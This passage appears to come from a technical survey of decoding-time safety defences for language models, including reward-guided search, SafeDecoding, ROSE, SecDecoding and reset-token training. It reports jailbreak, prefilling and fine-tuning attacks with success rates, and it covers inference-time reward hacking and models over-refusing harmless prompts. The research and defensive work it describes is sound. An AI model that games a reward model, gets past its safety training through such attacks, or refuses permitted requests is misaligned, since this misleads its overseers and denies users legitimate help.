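where the two terms are the times for one step of the base model and one of the reward model. With k = 10 and a reward model much smaller than the 2.7-billion-parameter base model, Khanov and colleagues found that an answer took about 1.9 times as long. With two models of equal size, the formula gives 11 times the computation, although the software can score the candidates in parallel. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a reward model of the same size. ARGS needed 211.6 minutes to write 100 answers of at most 150 tokens, more than two minutes each. Hu and colleagues later applied ARGS only after a rollback, so that most tokens would avoid this delay.

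Lin and Zhang also measured safety directly with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. ARGS lowered the attack success rate from 54.0% to 43.1% and refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 4.0%. On a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model, it lowered attack success only from 67.8% to 64.8%.

Another weakness of ARGS is that its reward model was trained on complete answers but is used to score fragments. A fragment such as "Mixing bleach with ammonia" might begin a warning or a recipe. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that the usual training does not constrain the scores of unfinished text. The training formula compares only whole answers, so a reward model could score every fragment 0 and every complete answer correctly, and still fit its training objective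 perfectly. ARGS would then choose tokens by the base model's probabilities alone until the last token. Real reward models do give fragments scores with some meaning, or ARGS would have had no effect, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

Rashid and colleagues addressed this by also training the reward model on fragments, treating each beginning of a preferred answer as better than the equally long beginning of the rejected one. The label is often arbitrary for a single pair, since both answers may begin the same way, but over many pairs the score comes to reflect how likely a beginning is to lead to a preferred answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting summaries beat those from ARGS 73% of the time. In dialogue the advantage was smaller, with 49% wins and 11% ties.

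### Controlled decoding: predicting how an answer will end

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, had already given the judge a more exact task. Their prefix scorer estimates the value of an unfinished answer, defined as

V(text so far) = the average final reward if the base model continues from here

Suppose three quarters of the continuations of "Mixing bleach with ammonia" are warnings, with a reward of 1, and the rest are instructions, with a reward of −1. The value of the fragment is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

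One way to train the scorer is to have the base model write many complete answers, score them with a reward model, and teach the scorer to predict the final reward from each partial answer, much as FUDGE's classifier is trained. Another version, CD-Q, uses the fact that the expected final reward of a partial answer equals the average of the expected rewards after each possible next token, weighted by the token's probability. It trains the scorer to make its successive estimates consistent with one another and with the final reward. A prefix scorer predicts how the answer will turn out, whereas some 2026 methods track the risk accumulated so far.

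Once the software has a value for each possible next token, it has to decide how far to depart from the base model's probabilities. Mudgal and colleagues chose the distribution π that maximises

β × (average value under π) − KL(π ‖ p)

where p is the base model's distribution and

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(token) × log(π(token) / p(token))

is the KL divergence, the same measure of drift that PPLM penalised. This KL-regularised objective treats safety as something the provider buys by moving away from the base model, with β setting how much departure a gain in value is worth. The solution is

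π(token) ∝ p(token) × exp(β × V(text so far + token))

which has the same form as GeDi's rule if the value is the logarithm of the chance that the text is safe.

The table applies the formula to two possible tokens. The base model gives 80% probability to a token with a value of −1 and 20% to a safer one with a value of +1.

| β | Probability of the safer token | Average value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
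| 0 | 20% | −0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 64.9% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 93.2% | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| No limit | 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 |

Raising β from 0 to 1 increases the average value by 0.90 and the divergence by 0.47. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.57 to the average value but a further 0.79 to the divergence, so each increment of safety requires more divergence than the last.

Mudgal and colleagues used KL divergence as a stand-in for lost ability, and avoided values above 10, where earlier work had found clear signs that models were overfitting to the reward. The stand-in is rough because a change of tone and a lost fact can produce the same divergence, though a user would mind the lost fact much more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises a similar objective over whole answers, but it builds one value of β into the model's weights. With controlled decoding, a provider can change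 β, or combine several rewards, from one answer to the next. For example, steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made answers longer, and Mudgal and colleagues cancelled this by adding a penalty on length, though this made the gain in quality smaller.

In practice, steering one token at a time did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. Results were much better when the method generated several blocks of up to 32 tokens, kept the one with the highest value and continued from there. This came closer to the performance of best-of-n, which generates n complete answers and returns the one with the highest reward, but did not match it. On unseen pairs of complete answers, the prefix scorers predicted human preferences correctly 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from.

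With blocks, however, the user can start reading much sooner than with best-of-n, because they wait for one block, at most 32 tokens in these tests, instead of n complete answers. In an easier test, where the reward was the answer's length, choosing among 6 blocks did as well as choosing among 50 whole answers. Mudgal and colleagues nevertheless reported that such techniques improved safety inconsistently and called for "extreme caution" in using them for safety.

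### When more search makes answers worse

Best-of-n can return worse answers as n grows, even though a larger n can never lower the highest score, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates. Suppose that one answer in 100 has a flaw that causes the reward model to score it above any sound answer. Best-of-n then returns a flawed answer whenever it generates one, which happens 1% of the time with one sample, 10% with ten and 99% with 500.

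Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that for best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods, true quality can change direction at most once as the search gets stronger. It may rise throughout, if the reward model is good enough, or fall from the start. In experiments it typically rises and then falls, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in unfavourable cases the gap between best-of-n and the best possible method grows at least in proportion to the reward model's error times the square root of n, so taking four times as many samples doubles this lower limit.

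The decline can be large. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) generated 1,024 answers per question with an 8-billion-parameter model on five tests of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. Best-of-n scored 53.5% on average, while taking the most common answer, which requires no reward model, scored 62.3%. The decline also began sooner with a general reward model than with one trained for mathematics. This is a bad sign for safety, because harmlessness has to be judged across far more situations than correctness in arithmetic.

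Most of this evidence comes from questions with a checkable answer. In Lin and Zhang's tests on difficult multiple-choice questions, best-of-n's accuracy peaked and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the reward kept rising. With 64 samples, it was still more accurate than the unassisted model. It also cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 54.0% to 34.3% and almost eliminated refusals of harmless prompts. With their smaller model and weaker reward model, 64 samples lowered attack success only from 67.8% to 65.9%. A provider therefore has to find the number of samples beyond which accuracy falls for its own reward model, and can't do so from the reward alone.

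Khalaf and colleagues propose finding it with a sample of answers that a more reliable judge has scored. They also recommend soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), so that a single inflated score matters less. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best β gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples upwards.

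Faria and Smith fixed the target instead. Their method, QAlign, starts with a complete answer, rewinds to a random point and writes a new ending. If the old and new answers have rewards r_old and r_new and lengths L_old and L_new, it accepts the new one with probability

min(1, exp(β × (r_new − r_old)) × L_old / L_new)

Repeating this many times produces samples from the distribution that best balances reward against KL divergence for the chosen β. More computation brings the samples closer to that distribution, whereas increasing n in best-of-n has roughly the effect of raising β. QAlign then picks the most common answer among its samples or, for open-ended tasks, the one most similar to the others. It scored 67.1% in the comparison above, and its error rate kept falling as computation grew. These results took hundreds of rewrites, too many for a live conversation.

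Another remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the predictor does this poorly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model was trained to score, so the software lowers its score. With this penalty, accuracy on school mathematics problems kept improving as n increased, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell.

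Over-optimisation also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots, choosing each action from 75 candidates. Soft selection with a moderate β beat the unsteered robot by eight or nine percentage points, but a very low β removed most of that gain. No single β was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error.

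## Contrastive defences against jailbreaks, 2024 to 2025

Searching among continuations made answers safer but took several times as long as ordinary decoding. In 2024, researchers returned to the faster approach behind DExperts, which shifts the base model's next-token predictions by the difference between two other models' predictions. They now used it against jailbreaks, which lower the rank of refusals among the candidate tokens. A defence had to raise that rank, preferably without also raising it for harmless requests.

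### SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding compares the base model with a copy fine-tuned to be safer. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, such as fraud and weapons, and had the base model answer each one twice. They fine-tuned the copy only on the answers that GPT-4 judged to be clear refusals, at most 72, which took under a minute. They avoided public safety datasets because training on another source's wording can change the first tokens of a model's answers so much that the two models no longer share sensible candidates for those tokens.

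For each of the first two tokens of an answer, the software does the following:

1. It runs both models on the text so far and sorts each model's tokens by probability.
2. It takes the top k tokens from each list, using the smallest k at which the lists share at least five tokens, and discards every token outside the overlap.
3. It gives each remaining token the score p + α(p′ − p), where p is the token's probability under the base model and p′ its probability under the safer model. The intervention strength α is 3.
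4. It normalises the scores and chooses a token.

The base model then generates the rest of the answer alone. The overlap in step 2 has much the same effect as the plausibility mask in contrastive decoding, since it usually removes tokens that are likely under only one of the models.

The table works through step 3 with invented probabilities, where "I" is the start of "I cannot".

| Request | First token | p | p′ | Score |
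|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear jailbreak | Sure | 0.80 | 0.10 | −1.30 |
| Clear jailbreak | I | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| Borderline request | Sure | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Borderline request | I | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

For the jailbreak, "Sure" scores 0.80 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.80) = −1.30, far below "I", which the safer model would also have chosen by itself. For the borderline request, SafeDecoding picks "I" even though both models give "Sure" a higher probability. Setting α to 1 would reproduce the safer model's probabilities exactly, so a value of 3 goes well past them. This helps against attacks that the safer model only partly detects, but it can also turn a harmless request into a refusal when the safer model is only slightly more likely to refuse than the base model.

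A score of −1.30 can't be a probability. Xu and colleagues write only that they normalise the scores to sum to one, and dividing by the total would give "Sure" −144% and "I" 244%. Their main tests used greedy decoding, which depends only on the order of the scores. A provider that samples must choose how to handle negative values. In the jailbreak, setting them to zero gives "I" 100%, and a softmax gives it 97%. In the borderline case, dividing by the total gives "I" 78% and a softmax gives it 62%, so the choice affects how often users see a refusal.

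The main results, with attack success judged by refusal keywords, were as follows.

| | Vicuna | Vicuna with SafeDecoding | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG attack | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN attack | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR attack | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception attack | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.70 | 6.63 | 6.38 | 6.07 |
| Time per token | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

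Used alone, the safer copy did worse than SafeDecoding. Vicuna's copy scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench because it refused many harmless prompts, and PAIR still succeeded against it 18% of the time. SafeDecoding probably avoids most of these false refusals because a refusal word must also be among the base model's likely tokens, and because the base model takes over after two tokens and can turn an opening such as "I'm" into a normal answer.

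SafeDecoding also depends on the model already having some tendency to refuse, which it then amplifies. On Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama 2, the DeepInception attack still succeeded every time, and PAIR's success rate fell only from 82% to 64%.

### Why the first tokens matter so much

Running a second model of the same size for every token would roughly double the computation. SafeDecoding runs it for only the first two tokens, or 1% of a 200-token answer, and most of the remaining overhead probably comes from the second model reading the prompt. Xu and colleagues intervened only at the start because Zou and colleagues, who invented GCG, had found that a model usually goes on to comply once it has begun with an affirmative phrase. They expected a model that began with a refusal to keep refusing.

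In 31 of 250 responses, the model refused and then complied. The keyword test misses such cases. This may explain why, on another chatbot, Guanaco, SafeDecoding cut DeepInception's success rate from 100% to 2%, even though GPT-4's rating of the harm fell only from 4.34 to 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explained both the success and the failure in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared chat models with their pretrained base models by measuring the KL divergence between each pair's next-token probabilities at every position in harmful answers to 330 instructions. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins and left the model's predictions deeper inside a harmful answer largely unchanged.

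This is possible because a model that gives the first token of a harmful answer zero probability will never write that answer, even if it would write the rest with certainty after that token.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers don't normally begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has almost no chance to learn how to recover from one.

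They first tested the idea by making the pretrained models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, so a few words reduced harmful answers almost as much as safety training, at least on plain harmful requests. They then ran prefilling attacks on the chat version of Llama 2. Five tokens of a harmful opening produced a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, and 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%.

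Fine-tuning can undo the same shallow protection. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and its harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The largest changes were again in the first tokens of its responses.

Forcing a model to begin with a very short opening helps less than forcing a full refusal. In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made each model begin its responses to 100 real-world jailbreak prompts with "I'm". The attack success rate fell from 85% to 19% on Qwen2-7B, but only from 85% to 38% on Vicuna. A model can follow "I'm" with "sorry" or with "happy to help", and SafeDecoding has little influence on the response after the second token.

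The weakness seems to lie more in how models respond to harmful text than in whether they recognise it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through an answer, the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. The model's internal state at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer grew longer. The shallowness also comes from how models are trained. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), between tokens 20 and 100, training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as much as ordinary preference training did.

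### Opposed prompts: ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding

A provider that uses SafeDecoding has to make a safer copy of each base model. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, avoided this by running one model under two system prompts. The normal prompt asks for a helpful, respectful and honest assistant whose answers are safe, and the reverse prompt asks for the opposite. If z is a token's logit under the normal prompt and z_rev its logit under the reverse prompt, the new logit is

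z − α × z_rev = (1 − α) × z + α × (z − z_rev)

with α = 0.5 for written answers. The left side is ROSE's formula, and the right side is the same thing rearranged to show how it resembles DExperts. The first term keeps part of the model's normal preferences and the second adds the contrast between the prompts.

When the prompts make no difference, as with most words in most answers, only the first term remains. At α = 0.5, this term halves every gap between logits, which has the same effect as raising the temperature to 2. This doesn't change the output of greedy decoding, because the top token stays the same, but sampled text would become more random even when there was nothing unsafe to avoid.

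At α = 1, the model's normal preferences vanish, and above 1 they count against a token, so the method starts to favour tokens to which the model normally assigns a low probability. Zhong and colleagues found that performance dropped at α = 1.1, although they attribute this more generally to disturbed logits.

ROSE most helped models that had the least safety training. On CValues, a test of safety and responsibility, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5% for Alpaca-7B. For Qwen-chat-7B, which had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, it rose from 89.19% to 89.25%.

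Some of the gain may have little to do with safety. Zhong and colleagues also tried a nonsense prompt about a "polka-dotted, acrobatic, and pineapple-scented juggler", which gave Alpaca about four fifths of the improvement on CValues. On a larger multiple-choice test, SafetyBench, the nonsense prompt didn't help, while the reverse prompt added 1.2 points in Chinese and 0.5 in English.

ROSE caused no measured loss of quality. Alpaca's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, went from 47.7 to 47.9, and its win rate on ordinary instructions, as scored by a judge, rose from 37.3% to 43.2%. But ROSE processes the query twice and computes two sets of logits for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. Software can run the two prompts in parallel, so the user's wait need not double.

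Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, kept the subtraction and trained the prompts. Their prompts are soft, meaning that they consist of adjustable vectors instead of words. Starting from a written safe prompt and its opposite, training pushes one towards refusing harmful requests and the other towards obeying them, while both have to preserve normal answers to harmless requests. This takes less than three minutes per model and 600 example answers. With z_safe and z_adv as the logits under the two prompts, the formula is

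z_safe − α × z_adv

again with α = 0.5 and greedy decoding.

Across seven models and five sets of harmful queries, the share of harmless answers rose from 71.4% with a written safe prompt to 92.4%. Most of the improvement came from weakly protected models. The share rose by 41.8 percentage points for an uncensored Llama 2, but by about 5 for Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, which were already above 92%.

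In the same comparison, subtracting the logits obtained with a harmful prompt, as ROSE does, gave 84.4% harmless answers, and subtracting those obtained without any system prompt gave 85.4%. Like the juggler result, this suggests that a written harmful prompt isn't essential to the effect.

The trained safe prompt appears to account for much of the defence's effect. Zhao and colleagues tested the uncensored Llama 2 on three query sets. When they subtracted the adversarial prompt's logits but used no safe prompt, only 15% to 19% of answers were harmless. The range was 68% to 92% with the safe prompt alone and 93% to 96% with both.

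The quality test was small, covering three models on 100 instructions from each of two benchmarks. Two models were almost unaffected, but Guanaco-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%. Like ROSE, the method processes two inputs at every step.

### SafeInfer: shifting the hidden state first

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, combined two interventions. The first changes the hidden state, the set of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. They showed the model about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers, and averaged the activity of the attention heads that most influence how a model learns from examples. Adding these averages together gives a vector v. While the model answers a user, the software changes the hidden state h about a third of the way through the layers:

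h′ = h + γ × v

with γ = 0.5.

The second step uses an unsafe model, which Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned on about 100 harmful questions and answers. Let p be a token's probability after the shift and q its probability under the unsafe model. The software takes the larger of p and q for each token and rescales these values to sum to one. Calling the result C, the score is

p − λ × C

with λ = 0.99. Suppose there are only two candidates. "Sure" has p = 0.80 and q = 0.90, and "I" has p = 0.20 and q = 0.10. The larger values are 0.90 and 0.20, which rescale to 0.818 and 0.182. "Sure" then scores −0.01 and "I" scores 0.02, so "I" wins. If the models agreed, C would equal p and every token would keep 1% of its probability, leaving the order unchanged. But because λ cancels nearly all of the base model's preference, a fairly small disagreement can overturn a strong favourite.

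On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, SafeInfer cut Llama 2's attack success rate from 20.0% to 2.7%. The decoding step alone did slightly better, at 1.9%, and the hidden-state shift alone reached 14.6%, but combining them worked best on the other five datasets. Mistral's rate fell proportionally less, from 65.0% to 21.5%. Banerjee and colleagues took the examples for both steps from their own dataset, HarmEval, and also tested on it, so the fall there from 21.6% to 1.1% is weaker evidence than the other results.

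The reported loss of ability was small. Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 46.90 to 46.47 and its accuracy on school mathematics from 22.29% to 22.07%. The unsafe model is as large as the base model and runs for every token, so the method roughly doubles the computation. Banerjee and colleagues used speculative decoding to offset part of the added delay.

### SecDecoding: a small pair with varying strength

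Wang and colleagues used the contrast between two small models to steer larger ones. For the Qwen2 family, the small models were a version with 1.5 billion parameters and a safer copy of it, and the larger ones had 7 and 72 billion parameters. They trained the copy on refusals to 36 harmful queries, as in SafeDecoding, but added 18 harmless questions with the small model's own answers so that the copy would stay close to the original on ordinary requests.

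If z is the large model's logit for a token, and z_safe and z_small are the logits from the safer copy and the original small model, the new logit at position t is

z + αₜ × (z_safe − z_small)

This is DExperts with a strength that changes during the answer:

αₜ = 10 × (1 − e^(−10 × dₜ)) × e^(−0.05 × (t − 1))

Here dₜ measures how much the small models' probabilities differ on a list of refusal tokens. It sums the differences over the tokens to which at least one of the models gives a reasonably high probability. If no token on the list meets that condition, dₜ is zero and the large model's logits don't change.

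| Position t | Disagreement dₜ | Strength αₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.9 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 3.7 |

The strength grows quickly with small differences between the safer copy and the original, and fades over the first few dozen tokens. SecDecoding can therefore still correct an answer that becomes harmful at the tenth or twentieth token, which SafeDecoding can't. But the safer copy's predictions have to stay very close to the original's on harmless questions, because a gap of only five percentage points produces a strength of nearly 4.

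*CoGate* (2026), a paper on generating secure program code, points out that these methods measure how much more likely a token is under the safer model than under the other model, but ignore how confident the safer model is. In SafeDecoding's formula, for example, a rise in probability from 5% to 25% adds as much to a token's score as a rise from 75% to 95%, although the safer model is much less confident in the first case.

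SecDecoding runs three models at once, which slowed Qwen2-72B to 68% of its normal speed and Llama3-70B to 32%. Wang and colleagues then had the safer small model draft tokens for the large one to check, which raised the speed to 151% of normal for Qwen2-72B and back to normal for Llama3-70B. The undefended models used for comparison apparently had no drafting model. Adding one would have made them faster too, so the figures with drafting understate how much the defence slows generation.

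*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) also uses a small model to draft tokens. This model has been trained to refuse even after a harmful opening. The method estimates whether a jailbreak is under way from how well the drafts match the combined system's choices, and uses that estimate to switch between a scheme that favours usefulness and one that favours safety.

Researchers have extended the approach to models that read images, a case Xu and colleagues had left open. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) combined contrastive decoding with a second adjustment to the whole answer, and reported lower attack success than with the other defences it tested.

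### How the original figures held up

The most serious doubt about SafeDecoding concerns over-refusal. MT-Bench contains ordinary tasks, so it is a poor test of how a model handles harmless questions that sound dangerous. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with XSTest, which includes 250 such questions. Llama 2 had an over-refusal rate of 17.8% without a defence, 20.1% with SafeInfer and 80.3% with SafeDecoding. Their description of the measure is muddled, because at one point they say they counted answers that fully complied, but they clearly treat a high figure as bad. The result also fits SafeDecoding's design, since its safer copy learns only from refusals and an α of 3 amplifies any extra caution.

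They also found that SafeDecoding worked, but less well than Xu and colleagues had reported. They used GPT-4 instead of a list of keywords to judge whether attacks succeeded, and found that SafeDecoding reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 37% to 13% and PAIR's from 52% to 10%. Xu and colleagues had measured 0% and 4% with SafeDecoding, but they used different attack prompts as well as a different judge.

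Wang and colleagues ran SafeDecoding on Qwen2 and Llama 3, both released in 2024. The attack success rates in the table are averages over seven attacks. In Just-Eval, a model rates answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity.

| Model | Measure | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Attack success | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2-7B | Just-Eval | 4.34 | 3.92 | 4.32 |
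| Qwen2-7B | MMLU | 64.0 | 62.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Attack success | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama3-8B | Just-Eval | 4.36 | 2.74 | 4.20 |
| Llama3-8B | MMLU | 64.3 | 23.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | Attack success | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama3-70B | Attack success | 90% | 71% | 12% |

On Llama3-8B, SafeDecoding stopped almost every attack, but ratings of the model's ordinary answers fell sharply, with helpfulness dropping from 4.37 to 2.29. On the two largest models, it stopped few attacks. By contrast, Xu and colleagues had reported near-total protection and small losses in quality for Vicuna.

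Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and most of the models they chose put SafeDecoding at a disadvantage. Three of the four were uncensored, and Xu and colleagues had already struggled with the uncensored model Dolphin. The fairest test is the one on Qwen2-7B, where SafeDecoding still worked against most attacks, though DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time and the Just-Eval score fell by about a tenth.

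The MMLU result for Llama3-8B deserves less weight than the Just-Eval result. The score of 23.4 is about what guessing among four options would give, but Wang and colleagues took the model's answer from the probabilities of the options, which an intervention on the first token directly changes. The set-up was also generally fragile. Self-Reminder, which only adds to the prompt an instruction to be responsible, cut the same score from 64.3 to 37.6 while improving the ratings of written answers.

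Wang and colleagues report that SecDecoding has an average Just-Eval score of 3.795 on Llama3-8B, but the five ratings behind it average 4.20, the value in the table above. The same model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 51.9 to 43.2, a larger drop than the "minimal degradation" they describe. They also report success on GPT-3.5, but four of the five rows of that comparison are identical to those for Qwen2-7B. That looks like a copying mistake, so the claim that SecDecoding works on closed models remains unproven.

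SafeDecoding was slower in this comparison too. It ran at 84% of normal speed on Qwen2-72B and 42% on Llama3-70B, so each token took 19% and 138% longer, compared with 7% and 3% in the original tests. Intervening on two tokens shouldn't take that long by itself. ICD, a defence that only adds an example of a refusal to the prompt, ran at 64% of normal speed on the same Llama model, which suggests that reading prompts took an unusually large share of the time. When a defence shortens answers, that delay is also spread over fewer tokens.

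## Training models to take back unsafe text, 2024 to 2026

Contrastive defences can't delete anything the model has already written, and RAIN, which can, is slow. From 2024, researchers tried training the model to write a special token when its draft is unsafe. The serving software removes the unsafe text when that token appears, so no second model has to check the answer during generation. But developers have to fine-tune each base model, which most decoding-time methods don't require.

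### Starting again with a reset token

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a reset token. When the token appears, the software discards everything before it and gives the user only what follows. When asked for a manifesto urging union workers to commit violence, a trained Llama model wrote "Sure,", then the reset token, and then a question about what the user wanted "in a non-violent way".

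The training data consist of prompts that each have a safe and an unsafe answer. In the supervised stage, the researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until a guard model, Llama Guard 2, judged the remaining beginning to be unsafe. The model then learns to follow that beginning with the reset token and the safe answer, by minimising

−log p(reset + safe answer | prompt + unsafe beginning) − log p(safe answer | prompt)

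The unsafe beginning appears only to the right of the bar, so this training doesn't make the model more likely to write it.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation on two kinds of pairs. One teaches the model to prefer an answer that starts unsafe, resets and then continues safely over the complete unsafe answer. The other teaches it to prefer a safe answer with no reset over one that starts safe, resets and then becomes unsafe. Llama reset in 0.2% of its answers to dangerous prompts after supervised training alone, and in 49.9% after both stages.

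The discarded draft stays in the model's context while the model writes a new answer, because the draft can help make the new answer safer. Keeping it there also means the software never has to rewind the KV cache, which is difficult with hybrid models.

Zhang and colleagues designed the method for one reset per answer. Earlier work by others used a backspace token that deleted one preceding token and could appear any number of times. That design did not fit easily with the usual chatbot training methods. With a single reset, the draft, the reset token and the new answer form one ordinary sequence. One reset also seemed to be enough, since the text after it was almost always safe in tests without an attack.

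The researchers started from pretrained models so that earlier safety training would not affect the comparison, and trained each one on the same data with and without resets. They used Llama Guard 2 to grade the answers to 1,033 dangerous prompts.

| | Llama-3-8B | With resets | Gemma-2-2B | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response rate, greedy decoding | 5.2% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
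| Harmful response rate, temperature 1 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 25.2% | 7.6% |
| Prompts with a harmful answer in ten tries | 66% | 16% | over 80% | 39% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.68 | 7.12 | 5.20 | 4.96 |

The abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1%, which is Gemma's final rate. The benefit was greatest under sampling, where a randomly chosen token can start a harmful answer that greedy decoding would have avoided. MT-Bench scores rose for one model and fell for the other, so resets had no consistent effect on helpfulness. Some of the safety gain may reflect the choice of grader, because Llama Guard 2 graded the answers and was also used to select the points at which the models learned to reset.

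About half of Llama's answers to dangerous prompts included a reset, although the model trained without resets answered only 5.2% of those prompts harmfully. Unless the new training made first drafts much worse, most of the resets were unnecessary. In one example, the model was already declining to write a guide to fake news when it reset and declined again at greater length. The preference pairs may be partly responsible, because their examples of a needless reset always end in an unsafe answer. Training therefore never directly discourages replacing one safe answer with another.

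Such a reset mainly slows the response. On the dangerous prompts, the first token the user would keep arrived about a second later on average, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of this slowdown with little change in safety, but lowering it by 20 doubled the harmful response rate. On general prompts, the added delay was small and throughput barely changed. These measurements leave out a problem with streaming, where the provider must either hold text back in case of a reset or withdraw text the user has already seen.

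### Replacing only the offending passage

A full reset suits a request that the model should refuse, but it is wasteful when a long and useful answer contains one offensive remark. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to correct the remark and keep the rest:

1. The model writes a backtrack token that names the policy it has broken, such as the one on toxicity.
2. It repeats the offending passage word for word, which marks what to remove.
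3. It writes a replace token, followed by a safe version of the passage.
4. It continues the answer from there.

Suppose a complete answer takes 1,000 tokens, and the model writes a 20-token insult after the first 800. With a full reset, the model writes 821 tokens that are discarded, including the reset token, and then the whole answer, for a total of 1,821. With BSAFE, the only extra tokens are the insult, its repetition and two special tokens, for a total of 1,042. The user also keeps the first 800 tokens unchanged, whereas a fresh answer might be worse.

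Naming the policy lets a provider adjust each kind of correction separately by changing the logit of its token. For example, a medical researcher could turn off corrections of medical information and leave the others on.

To create training data, Sel, Li and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers in which the answer starts normally, turns harmful and then gets corrected. They tested four small Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on 100 cases with prefilled answers that started normally and then turned harmful. After training, the attack success rate fell from 52–69% to 6–9%.

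In the same test, a reset method reduced attack success on Gemma 2 9B only from 52% to 45%, compared with 9% for BSAFE. This comparison probably exaggerates BSAFE's advantage, because the test cases have the same form as BSAFE's training data and the reset method appears to lack Zhang and colleagues' reset token. It appears to be Qi and colleagues' training, which teaches a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer.

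BSAFE did not appear to reduce quality. Gemma 2 9B solved 66.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 66.4% before, and its score on the harder MATH problems stayed at 35.4%. But the training data included practice questions from both benchmarks, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models answered other questions.

### Deleting a stated number of tokens

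In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) later trained a model on data made by BSAFE's recipe and compared it with an ordinary instruction-tuned model on everyday chatbot prompts. The judge, Gemini 2.0, preferred the ordinary model 71.8% of the time and the BSAFE-style model 28.2%. The researchers, some of whom had worked on BSAFE, blamed the generated examples, which tended to be generic and contain weaker answers.

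The new method starts with a good answer written by the model to be trained and inserts a harmful passage at a plausible point. The original answer then serves as the correct continuation, in the model's own style. With these data, the trained model won 49.4% of comparisons against the ordinary model's 50.6%, nearly eliminating its earlier disadvantage.

They also shortened the correction. The model writes a token for the category of violation and then a command to delete the last X tokens, without repeating the passage. This cuts the example above from 1,042 tokens to 1,022. In their tests, it saved an average of 72.6 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE, or roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model. As with the reset token, the deletion affects only what the user sees, and the model's stored state still contains the passage. If the model makes X too small, part of the passage stays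 in the answer.

After supervised training, the models go through reinforcement learning, in which a language model acting as a safety critic checks what they write. The rewards are as follows.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Writes a harmful answer without deleting anything | −1 |
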